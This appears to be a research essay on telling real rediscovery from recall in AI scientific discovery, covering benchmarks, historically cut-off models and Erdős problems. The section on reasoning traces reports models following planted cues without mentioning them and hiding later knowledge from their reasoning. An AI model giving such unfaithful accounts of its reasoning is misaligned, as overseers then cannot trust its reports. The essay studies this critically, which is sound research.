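The refinements came in experiments where programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs and could use many more operations. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of objects not used in the search. The best program classified 84.1% of the final test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network and 77.7% for a linear model. It added noise to its inputs, multiplied features together, rescaled each gradient to a fixed length, and summed its weights during training, which gives the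 same predictions as averaging them. All four resemble techniques already published by people.

People found these resemblances by cleaning up and interpreting messy code, so they may have read too much into it. Better evidence comes from repeated runs in which Real and colleagues started from the working network and evolved programs that had little time to train. All 30 runs produced learning-rate decay, which shrinks the training steps over time. When programs got ten times as many passes through the data, only 3 of 30 runs produced it. Evolution evidently arrived at this method because it helped on the task.

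### What the researchers supplied

Backpropagation emerged under the tightest restrictions. Programs could use only the operations that a two-layer network needs, and each program's three parts had the same lengths as in a known solution. The operations included no general way to take derivatives, but one of them returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. This is the derivative of the function that the network applies to its first layer, and the only derivative the program needed. Because a neural network had generated the labels, the researchers knew that a good solution existed.

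Real and colleagues lifted most of these restrictions for the photographs, but they kept the division into Predict and Learn, which already contains the idea of improving a prediction from labelled examples. This division also rules out some methods. They point out that programs handle one example at a time, so the search could not find techniques that work on batches of examples.

*AutoML-Zero* also used far more trial and error than an LLM agent can. The experiments with photographs used 10,000 processes, and a typical search ran for five days. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second in each process, that comes to 9 to 43 trillion programs, each scored automatically. An LLM agent working on a research problem can test perhaps a few hundred ideas. *AutoML-Zero* therefore shows that backpropagation can be found without recall when each trial takes very little compute,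 but it doesn't show how often an agent would find it. Using an LLM to suggest the changes would reduce the number of trials but also make recall possible again.

### Models trained on old text

Language models with an early training-data cutoff are closer to LLM agents. In the best-known proposal for using one, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would consider a system that passed to be artificial general intelligence. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, similarly propose judging AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

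Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, doubts that language models can make such a discovery. He argues that they are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deduction, but can't generate new explanatory hypotheses. His main example is general relativity, because very little observational data pointed to it. That seems a fair objection to the idea that a model could learn the theory from measurements alone. But by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so a model could start from those ideas. The test would then measure only the remaining steps, and the person who wrote the prompt would have chosen the problem, whereas Einstein had to choose it himself.

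Several teams now train models on historical text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights and is the largest such model they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, which they trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Their paper also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models by economic historians with 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

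Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. Their strict standard required the right year and a correct fact that wasn't in the question, while their lenient standard required only the fact. The table shows the results for the conversational versions of three models and the base versions' scores on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science.

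| | talkie-1930 | TypewriterLM | GPT-1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1930 | 1913 | 1900 |
| Weights | 13 billion | 7.24 billion | 3.29 billion |
| Earlier events recalled, strict | 34.5% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Earlier events recalled, lenient | 53.3% | 20.3% | 13.5% |
| Later events recalled, strict | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Later events recalled, lenient | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| School science | 35.6% | 27.9% | 23.9% |

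Levine and colleagues propose testing whether models trained on pre-1931 text can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the machines Turing described in 1936. They don't report results for these, but they did test whether the models could write short Python programs after seeing a few examples. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though the larger ones did better. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encoded messages by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model must have got this from the examples and its general knowledge, but it is a very small step.

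For more recent methods, *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes models with yearly cutoffs. For each year from 2000 onwards, the researchers made a new version by training the previous year's version further on the new year's text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checked conversational versions by asking for the winners of US presidential elections. The version with a 1999 cutoff correctly named Bill Clinton for 1992 and none of the five later winners on the list. Such a short test would catch widespread leakage of later text into the training data but could easily miss a few documents.

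### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues report that talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, although they call models like theirs "contamination-free by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion weights could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s. The team had filtered the documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some later text.

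Wrong dates are one cause of leakage. TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, produced text saying that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced a likely source to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The library catalogue they used gives the print year for a book, but for a serial it may give the year the series began, so their filter let through volumes published decades later. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the same error let in the journal of the House of Representatives, which dates from 1789. Scientific journals are serials too, so this error could let in the papers that matter most in a test of rediscovery.

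A correctly dated book can also contain newer text. Modern editors add introductions and footnotes, and libraries add stamps and catalogue notes. Transcription can add later knowledge too. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems read old scans more accurately than older software but tend to insert modern facts that aren't on the page.

Leakage can also occur when developers train the model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues wrote talkie's first training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers, rewarded the better ones, and trained talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The grading left the 7-billion-parameter version with a habit of answering in listicles. In a test of discovery, a modern grader could affect more than style. If it was trained on general relativity and rewards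 physics that fits the theory, it can gradually steer the model towards the theory without ever stating it.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word of an answer in their training examples to come from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people checked for later knowledge, and an LLM helped select the rest.

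The recall figures allow a rough estimate of what share of later events leaked into each model's training data. If a model recalls leaked events as easily as ordinary ones, that share is its recall rate for later events divided by its rate for earlier ones. Under the lenient standard, this gives 0.6/20.3, or about 3%, for TypewriterLM and 0.9/53.3, or about 2%, for talkie. Lucky guesses would make these estimates too high, but leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than famous older ones, which would make them too low.

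Both teams also measured how well each model predicted the text of descriptions of events from different decades. The descriptions became harder to predict around the cutoff, which suggests that the cutoffs are broadly real. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, such averages can't rule out leakage, and a single leaked paper could be enough to reveal a method.

Even with these leaks, a dated corpus removes far more later knowledge than the instructions that Li and colleagues tested.

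### Why failure is hard to interpret

If one of these models failed to derive general relativity, we would learn very little, because the models also fail at much easier tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test where guessing gives about 25%, GPT-1900 scores slightly below that and TypewriterLM slightly above it, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scores 51.6%. Even models from the Qwen3-4B family often failed in Zhao and colleagues' unlearning experiments.

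Some of the weakness comes from the quality of the training text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on standard machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They also trained a modern twin of talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, especially on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

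The corpus may also lack the science that a model would need to build on. About 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from Harvard Library books, and 0.13% comes from Royal Society papers. All of it is in English, as is nearly all of talkie's, whereas Einstein published his early work on relativity in German. *GPT-1905*, whose cutoff is just before special relativity, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. Its developer describes it as knowing Lorentz's theory of the electron, but that doesn't mean it can calculate with the theory.

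According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the developer of GPT-1900 gave one version extra training on pre-1900 physics texts, as a step towards reinforcement learning for discovery. This version needed a new base model because the standard one had trained on some later text.

A model may also have learned something that its answers don't show. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, first scored models by the probability they gave to each possible answer. Talkie's base version ranked highest in every category, perhaps partly because it gives higher probability to the old-fashioned style of the correct answers. In another of the paper's comparisons, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 out of 100 for knowledge and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. So a current model can appear to have learned more about a historical period than a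 model trained only on text from that period and earlier.

Larger models should make failures more informative. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a model comparable to GPT-3 (2020). They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far weaker than the agents that used weak supervision on the LHC data.

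### A clean test for weak supervision

To test whether a language model could reinvent weak supervision, a team would need a training cutoff before both the 2017 paper on CWoLa and the older work on noisy labels. The LHC agents also had one pure sample, which makes their task a case of what computer scientists call learning from positive and unlabelled examples. The team would therefore have to search that literature for earlier sources too. The team should also date every volume and web page in the corpus separately.

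Models with yearly cutoffs could help distinguish recall from rediscovery. If success on this problem rose sharply in the year an equivalent method first appeared, but success on other problems of similar difficulty did not, the later models were probably recalling the method. Talkie's 1930 cutoff would guard better against recall, but its training data would also lack computer programs and the lemma behind the proof, which Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. The team could still pose the problem in words, since the step from one ratio to the other needs only algebra.

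The model must also be capable enough that a failure to rediscover the method would be informative. It should be able to find a rule that separates two groups when every example is labeled correctly, and to apply weak supervision once someone explains it. If it can't do both, the team should stop there.

The problem should be worded in the style of the model's period and reveal as little of the method as possible. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in the style of about 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. For talkie, the problem could concern sacks of seed from twenty merchants, each containing an unknown share of an inferior variety. The model would receive measurements of individual seeds, along with irrelevant prices and delivery dates, and have to find a rule for picking out the inferior seeds. With twenty sacks,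 it would have to work out which comparisons are useful, whereas a layout with only two would almost suggest the comparison, as the two files may have done for the LHC agents. The team should then score the rule on seeds whose variety is known, because an LLM judge might give credit for a vague resemblance to CWoLa.

Finally, the team needs a second version of the model that has seen the method. They could make one by copying the dated model late in its training and adding several descriptions of weak supervision to the copy's remaining text, much as Chang and colleagues added invented facts to their model's training text. The two versions would then differ only in their exposure to the method. Comparing talkie with its modern twin would not be enough, because the twin has also read about computers, statistics and much else.

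If the version trained without the descriptions succeeded in 6 of 300 attempts and the version trained with them succeeded in 60 of 300, about a tenth of the second version's successes would probably have happened without them. If neither version succeeded, the team would learn only that the model was too weak for the test.

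## Known equations, with and without disguise

Models trained only on old text are too weak for most tests of discovery. Researchers can instead use a current model and change the question, so that a remembered answer is hard to recognise or wrong. Many of these tests use equation discovery, in which a system receives measurements and must find the formula behind them.

If the measurements come in columns named m1, m2, r and F, a model trained on physics textbooks can write down Newton's law of gravitation without reading the numbers. The table shows three ways to disguise the law.

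| Form | Equation | How memory can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $F = G m_1 m_2/r^2$ | The column names give the law away |
| Renamed | $y = k\,a\,b/c^2$ | The model may recognise the pattern in the data |
| Rewritten | $r = \sqrt{G m_1 m_2/F}$ | The model can recall the law and solve it for r |
| Altered | $F = G m_1 m_2/r^3$ | The model can recall the general form, but must measure the exponent |

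Renaming removes a retrieval cue, but the remembered formula is still correct. Renaming also removes knowledge that a physicist could fairly use, such as the fact that the two masses play the same role. *PhysGym*, a set of simulated physics experiments, therefore lets testers control how much of this prior knowledge the agent gets.

The remembered formula is wrong only under the altered law. Doubling the distance under that law cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter, so a model that still answers with $r^2$ has evidently recalled the formula rather than fitted the data.

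### Rewritten equations

The standard test set for equation discovery contains 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, had the small model Llama-3.1-8B propose formulas for them over many rounds. Its error fell sharply within the first few rounds. They take this as a sign of memorisation, since a real search would improve more gradually.

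They then built two sets of harder problems. For the first set of 111, they used algebra software to solve Feynman equations for one of the input variables, as in the rewritten form of Newton's law. For the second set of 128, they combined familiar terms with invented ones. In chemistry, for example, a familiar term for the speed of a reaction is $-kA$, where $A$ is the concentration of a substance, and an invented one is $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$.

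Averaged over all methods and models, the rewritten equations were much harder than the originals, even when the formulas were equally long. This is consistent with memorisation, although formulas of the same length can differ in how hard they are to fit.

The benchmark also tests for recall by giving the model the description of the problem but none of the data. GPT-4o-mini still got 8 of the 111 rewritten equations right (7.2%). This figure probably understates the role of memory, because Shojaee and colleagues had already removed the rewritten problems that an LLM could solve without data. On the invented equations, the models without data scored zero, except for GPT-4o-mini, which scored about 5% in physics.

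Given the data and 1,000 model calls per problem, the best method solved 31.5% of the rewritten equations. It used GPT-4o-mini to write candidate formulas as programs and an evolutionary search to improve them. The paper gives 28.1% as the best result on the invented equations, but that figure covers only materials science. When each field is weighted by its number of problems, no combination of method and model solved more than about 14% of the invented equations. All three models in the study are old and weak by the standards of 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

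*A-SR* (2026), which tests a newer system on LLM-SRBench, warns that rewritten equations can keep recognisable pieces of algebra and that the descriptions still give useful hints. An LLM related to GPT-4o may be able to guess the invented terms in the other equations, since GPT-4o both proposed those terms and judged whether they were new.

### Altered laws

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered the laws themselves in *NewtonBench*. They changed operators or constants in 12 well-known laws, for instance by turning a square into a cube, and changed the units of each law's physical constant to keep the equation consistent. This produced 108 laws at three levels of difficulty, with the hard ones furthest from the original.

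The agent chooses the inputs of each experiment and receives the result. In the simplest setting, it observes the output of the law directly. In the others, the law is part of a larger system. For example, the agent might see only how an object moves and have to infer the force using other equations from the prompt. An answer counts as correct if it has the right form, whatever the values of its constants.

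The table shows the percentage of laws that four models found without being able to run code.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone, easy | 92.4 | 98.6 | 91.0 | 20.1 |
| Law alone, hard | 83.3 | 66.7 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| Complex system, easy | 68.8 | 61.8 | 46.5 | 7.6 |
| Complex system, hard | 29.9 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Average of all settings | 72.9 | 65.0 | 47.5 | 5.3 |

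GPT-4.1 almost certainly knows Newton's law, yet it found few of the altered laws, so remembering the originals is not enough. But recall can supply most of the formula for the easy laws, so Zheng and colleagues go too far when they say that recall cannot solve these problems and that models have to reason from first principles. In the gravitation task, the inputs are called m1, m2 and dist, and the output is called gravitation_force. A model can recall that the force depends on the product of the masses and a power of the distance, then find the exponent by running two experiments that differ only in distance. If doubling the distance divides the force by eight, the exponent is 3, because $2^3 = 8$.

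The drop from easy to hard laws doesn't measure the effect of memory either, because the hard laws are also more complicated, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would include the 12 original laws and compare them with altered laws of the same length.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier interactive benchmarks for mostly using standard laws with shifted parameters and a known set of variables, which leaves out the conceptual part of discovery. In its benchmark, agents place test particles in simulated worlds with unusual forces and watch how the particles move.

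Recall is also insufficient when the task is to improve on the published answer. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) collected 118 problems from current research and asked models for formulas that predict new observations better than the published ones do. A successful formula can't be a copy of the published one, though it may be a small change to it. The paper finds that current LLMs can sometimes beat the published formulas, but not reliably, and that agents often fail to pick the best formula they have proposed.

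### Why a test needs a baseline without an LLM

Zheng and colleagues left out traditional equation-finding programs because these can't handle laws inside a larger system, so we don't know how many of the simpler laws a program without any knowledge of physics would have found. The Blaschke-curve study shows how much such a comparison can matter.

Zeytuncu's agent, GPT-5.6 Sol set to low reasoning effort, took 143 seconds to settle on its cubic equation for the lines. On the 480 unseen lines, the equation had a root-mean-square residual (a measure of typical error) of $8.88\times10^{-17}$, about the size of rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic.

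This is less impressive than it sounds, because the cubic can be found by solving linear equations. Three numbers, $u$, $v$ and $w$, describe each line, and an equation in which every term has degree three has ten possible terms, such as $u^3$, $u^2v$ and $uvw$. Inserting the numbers for one line gives one linear equation for the ten unknown coefficients, so 320 lines give 320 equations. A standard calculation then shows whether any coefficients, other than all zeros, satisfy them all.

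Zeytuncu later ran this routine for degrees one to five. It found no solution at degrees one and two, and exactly one at degree three, apart from an overall scale. The coefficients of that cubic agreed with the agent's to about 14 decimal places. At degree four it found three independent solutions, as we would expect if they are the cubic multiplied by $u$, $v$ or $w$. Zeytuncu concludes that the experiment doesn't show that an agent is needed to find the cubic from these data.

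The experiment doesn't exclude recall either. The prompt withheld the theorem but named Blaschke products, which could have led the model to recall the theorem from pretraining. The agent was told not to open other files, but it had unrestricted access to the file system. The program that generated the data included its own cubic fit. There is no sign that the agent opened it, but Zeytuncu says the audit of the run is incomplete.

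A program without an LLM has no training text to remember, so its success rate shows how easily the answer can be found without having seen it. If it succeeds as often as the agent, the agent's success isn't evidence of memory or invention. If it fails, the agent may have remembered the answer or may be better at searching. To tell which, testers also need a problem whose answer was not in the training data.

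### A formula that was not yet public

In March 2026, Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga worked with an AI agent to find a formula for how strongly waves on deep water interact when several of them meet. They gave the same problem to other agents before the formula was public, as they report in *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026). The discovery also came after the stated training-data cutoffs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the models they used.

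The agents received a program that calculates the exact strength of the interaction for any allowed set of wave frequencies, but gives no formula. In the case they studied, two of the $n$ waves have negative wavenumbers, which means that they point in the opposite direction to the others. Let $U$ be the smaller of the two squared frequencies of these waves, and let $x_j$ be the squared frequencies of the rest. Apart from a simple factor, the strength is

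$$\Phi_n=\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S|}\Big(U-\sum_{j\in S}x_j\Big)_+^{\,n-3}.$$

The sum runs over every subset $S$ of the remaining waves, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of waves in $S$. The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets becomes zero. As the frequencies change, terms switch on and off, so different polynomials apply in different regions.

For example, take five waves with $U = 16$ and $x_j$ values of 9, 9 and about 24. The empty subset gives $16^2 = 256$, and each 9 subtracts $7^2 = 49$. All the other terms are zero, because 9 + 9 and 24 are both larger than 16. The result is 158.

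The six agent configurations were two settings of Claude Opus 4.8, two versions of OpenAI's Codex, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Fugu Ultra. Each ran once with each of three prompts. One prompt gave no hint about the form of the answer. Another gave a true hint, that the answer is a different polynomial in each region. The third gave a false hint, that a single ratio of polynomials works everywhere. The table shows how far the 18 runs got.

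| | No hint | False hint | True hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete formula | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Right kind of sum, with an error or a missing case | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct general formula in one region only | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Rejected the hint, found no formula | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the six runs with the true hint produced a complete formula, and none of the six with the false hint did. If the hint made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Agents given the true hint were also told to test frequencies on both sides of each boundary, while those given the false hint were told to stay away from the boundaries. The effect of the hint therefore can't be separated from the effect of this advice.

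Most runs stopped at the same stage. Fifteen found the formula for the simplest region, where only the term $U^{n-3}$ remains, and fifteen recognised that other regions need other polynomials. Eight identified all the boundaries, but only four combined the pieces. Two of the Claude runs without a hint derived correct formulas for several regions but failed to join them and reported only the simplest one.

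Codex 5.5 came closer without a hint. It found the alternating sum but used ordinary powers, so negative values no longer became zero. In the example with $U = 16$, its formula adds $(16-18)^2 = 4$ and gives 162 instead of 158. The agent missed the error because none of its 20 test points involved such a negative value. Fugu left out one of the waves and also tested its formula mostly at points where the missing wave made no difference.

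Zhou and colleagues then tried small teams without hints, in which a lead agent assigned work to two others and checked their results. Both teams, one built on Claude Opus 4.8 and the other on Codex 5.5, found the complete formula, so the models could reach it without recalling it or receiving a hint about its form. But the teams used more computation, and the researchers had designed the workflow after studying how single agents failed on this problem.

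None of the equation-finding programs or machine-learning methods tested recovered the formula. These included PySR and Operon, which evolve formulas to fit data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these programs, because they had to work from a fixed table of values, while the agents could choose new frequencies after every failure. Still, this case differs from the Blaschke case in both respects that matter, because the answer was not available to memorise and the simple baselines did not find it.

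This is about the strongest evidence available for reinvention, though the agents built on a known rule. The alternating sum follows the familiar method for overlapping regions, which is to add the parts and subtract whatever has been counted twice. That method must have appeared in many textbooks in the models' training data, but the agents still had to work out that it applied to water waves.

### Invented worlds

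A new formula can serve this purpose only until it appears in the training data. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) avoids this problem by generating new systems from private random seeds. Each system, or "world", is a set of equations for something like an ecosystem, a chemical reaction or a network. The agent runs experiments within a limited budget and has to work out the form of the equations, including the number of hidden quantities. A separate program fits the coefficients of the equations the agent proposes.

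In one world, the agent can measure two populations and change the supply of nutrients. The populations depend on two hidden resources, each of which feeds one population while the other population uses it up. The only hint of these resources in the prompt is a statement that resource conditions may matter.

The generator could produce a famous law by accident, so in most of the 20 domains Ji and colleagues discard any world that matches one of 300 named laws. About one in 20,000 candidates matched in the two generators they checked.

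Nine models from 2026 each attempted the same 80 worlds. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the other seven solved between 17 and 24. A world without randomness counted as solved if the agent's final equations predicted unseen experiments with an error below a tenth of the system's own variation. Some of those experiments used conditions the agent could not have tested.

To compare these scores with baselines that don't use an LLM, the table shows results for the 64 worlds without randomness. The last column favors the baselines because it counts every world that at least one of them solved on any of the datasets they received.

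| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | All baselines together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds that change over time (48) | 30 | 22 | 4 |
| Static and causal worlds (16) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The two best agents did no better than the baselines in the static and causal worlds, so their successes there are weak evidence of anything special about LLMs. They did far better than the baselines in the worlds that change over time, where they can't have recalled the complete equations.

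The agents could still draw on familiar parts. The prompt describes the setting in ordinary scientific terms, and the generator builds its equations from common pieces such as saturation, where a response levels off as its cause grows. An experiment by Ji and colleagues indicates how much knowing such a part helps. They built pairs of worlds that share a mechanism, and gave some agents the true equations of the first world before they investigated the second. These agents solved the second world in 10 of 36 attempts, while agents that started without any equations solved it in 4 of 35. A gap of this size could be chance. When Ji and colleagues also counted agents that had found correct equations for the first world themselves, agents with correct equations succeeded in 15 of 42 attempts and those without in 5 of 64, which is much harder to attribute to chance. In a control world without the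 shared mechanism, correct equations made little difference.

Unsatz is therefore a good comparison for ruling out recall of whole answers, but it does not rule out the use of prior knowledge. It also scores predictions rather than formulas, so an agent can pass without finding the hidden equations. Of the 230 final programs that passed, 224 had different terms from the true program.

The benchmark would provide more evidence about recall if it also included famous laws. Ji and colleagues already have a list of named laws to filter out. If they put some of them back and tested them under the same rules as invented equations of similar difficulty, the gap between the two success rates would estimate how much memory helps.

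### Reasoning traces as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents also leave logs of the programs they ran. These traces can reveal recall when the model names a source in them, as GPT-5 did with CWoLa. But a trace that looks like a derivation doesn't rule out recall, because a model that already knows the answer can also write a derivation of it.

According to Zeytuncu's log, the agent first considered whether the diagonals meet at a fixed point, then tried a quadratic equation, and only then found the cubic. This looks like the work of someone who didn't know the answer. But the instructions required the agent to record the hypotheses it had discarded, so the log would probably have contained some even if the agent had recalled the cubic. Zeytuncu says that such logs can't certify faithful reasoning or rule out recall.

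He cites two experimental studies of the problem, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by Chen and colleagues in 2025. In both, the researchers planted a cue to the answer in the prompt. The models often followed the cue but didn't mention it when explaining their answers. The researchers could detect this by comparing the answers with and without the cue. Researchers usually can't make such a comparison for a memory, because they can't temporarily remove it from the model.

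The forecasting experiment on simulated ignorance is closer to the case of memory, because knowledge of later events improved the forecasts but showed in fewer than 2% of the reasoning texts. If a model with the memory produces a clean trace, one with no sign of that knowledge, 98% of the time, and a model without it always does, then a clean trace lowers the odds of exposure by only about 2%. An agent that has not been told to hide its knowledge may mention it more often, so its trace could be somewhat more informative in ordinary research tasks.

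Published traces may also be incomplete or edited. The surviving record of the original discovery of the water-wave formula contains the researchers' prompts but not the agent's replies. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the logs of the 18 later runs as chronological accounts to make them easier to compare. They describe these accounts as their own interpretation and kept the original records.

An agent's actions are usually better evidence of whether it recalled a method than its explanations are. Codex 5.5 mishandled negative values and chose test points that failed to expose the mistake. Both are hard to reconcile with remembering the correct formula, though a model may also misremember a formula.

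Testers can also check a trace by altering the data. If an agent writes a careful derivation of the inverse-square law from measurements, testers can replace the measurements with ones generated by an inverse-cube law and run the agent again. If it writes much the same derivation and again arrives at the inverse square, the answer did not come from the derivation.

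## Erdős problems whose answers may already be in print

An unsolved problem in mathematics should be a cleaner test of an agent than a disguised law of physics, because the model has no published answer to remember. But someone first has to establish that the problem is unsolved. Many recent attempts have used the problems of Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. AI systems have answered some of them since late 2025, but many of the answers were already in print.

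### What "open" means on the Erdős Problems site

The mathematician Thomas Bloom had trouble keeping track of which of Erdős's problems people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine, he started a list for his own use in early 2023 and put it on a website, Erdős Problems. By the end of October 2025 it contained 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked as open.

Nobody can check so many Erdős problems against the whole mathematical literature. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a more modest definition, by which a problem is "open" if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one.

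Such a search can easily fail. The solution may use different terms, or follow from a more general theorem proved by people who had never heard of the problem. It may also be older than the problem. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to the conjecture in problem #707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. The answer to #333 follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős and a colleague had proved in a paper that predates the question.

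Erdős scattered his problems across many papers and talks. As a result, mathematicians have spent much effort on problems that others had already solved, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

### Finding an answer and solving a problem

That paper includes a chapter by Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke on using GPT-5 to search for lost solutions. According to Scientific American, the search began when Sawhney, who had been trying out ChatGPT as a way to check the literature, asked it about an Erdős problem and it gave him a reference to a solution. He then contacted Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, and they looked for more. They found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not list as solved, and partial progress on ten others.

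These finds are useful, but they are not rediscoveries. GPT-5 pointed to papers that people could read, so nobody had to ask whether it had worked out the mathematics itself.

"The model found a solution to an open problem" can mean that it produced a new proof or that it found one already in print, so the two are easy to confuse. After GPT-5.2 Pro produced an answer to Problem #333, people on social media briefly celebrated the problem as the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI. Feng et al. at Google DeepMind corrected the claim, because their own agent had already found Erdős's earlier theorem. They attributed the mistake to an honest oversight. GPT-5.2 Pro had given a proof and the Erdős problems website listed the problem as open, so the conclusion must have seemed safe.

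The mathematician Terence Tao started a community register of AI contributions to Erdős problems. It separates AI solutions that stand alone from those found alongside a published solution and those that build on published work. Citing the register, Scientific American reports that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. A problem can have several rows in the register, so counting rows can overstate the number of problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, therefore counts the distinct problems in each category separately from the rows. The survey used the register page as of 4 September 2026, when the latest data were from 30 June.

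### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Feng and colleagues ran the most systematic study of these problems. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked as open. The agent's built-in verifier, which worked in ordinary language, discarded most of the answers, and human mathematicians graded the rest.

| Stage | Number |
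|---|---|
| Problems marked as open | 700 |
| Answers the verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers people could definitely grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

The 50 answers that were correct but didn't solve the intended problem came from flawed or misread problem statements. Sometimes the statement on the site, or Erdős's original, left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often, Aletheia interpreted a technical term in a valid but unintended way, because nobody had given it the site's definitions. A program that checks proofs would have accepted these answers as long as the formal statement contained the same mistake.

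Feng and colleagues now count four of the study's 13 solutions as new and nine as already in the literature. The abstract gives an earlier count of five new and eight already in the literature, which *From Solvers to Research* repeats. After the paper appeared, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn pointed out that the solution to #935 matched one he had posted on the site, and Feng and colleagues reclassified it.

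| | Problems, after the correction |
|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, later found in earlier work | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia located a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The number of new solutions had already fallen from nine to five before publication, as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. They describe this search as the longest and hardest part of the project, harder than checking the proofs.

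### Four solutions that somebody else had found

For the four problems in the third row of the table, Feng and colleagues searched the agent's logs and found no sign that it had opened the earlier solutions. This rules out copying during the run, but the model could still have reproduced a solution it learned in training without crediting the source, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". This is much more likely for some of the four problems than for others.

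Problem #397 concerns the central binomial coefficients $C_n = \binom{2n}{n}$, which count the ways to choose half of $2n$ objects. Erdős asked whether only finitely many products of distinct coefficients equal a product of others. Aletheia answered no, with an identity that holds for every whole number $k \ge 3$:

$$C_k\,C_{2k-2}\,C_{8k^2-8k+2} = C_{k-1}\,C_{2k}\,C_{8k^2-8k+1}.$$

For $k=3$, this gives $C_3C_4C_{50} = C_2C_6C_{49}$. The small coefficients multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right. The two sides are equal because $C_{50}$ is exactly 3.96 times $C_{49}$, and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544.

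GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's proof system Aristotle, later produced the same counterexample. Then somebody noticed that the problem was essentially a question from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A poster on a mathematics forum had called it "too easy". Competition problems with solutions are common on the web, so recall seems the more likely explanation. The fact that two models produced the same identity adds little evidence, since both may have learned it from the same forum. But a strong solver could find the identity without having seen it by starting from the ratio of neighbouring coefficients, which is a simple fraction, $C_n/C_{n-1} = 2(2n-1)/n$.

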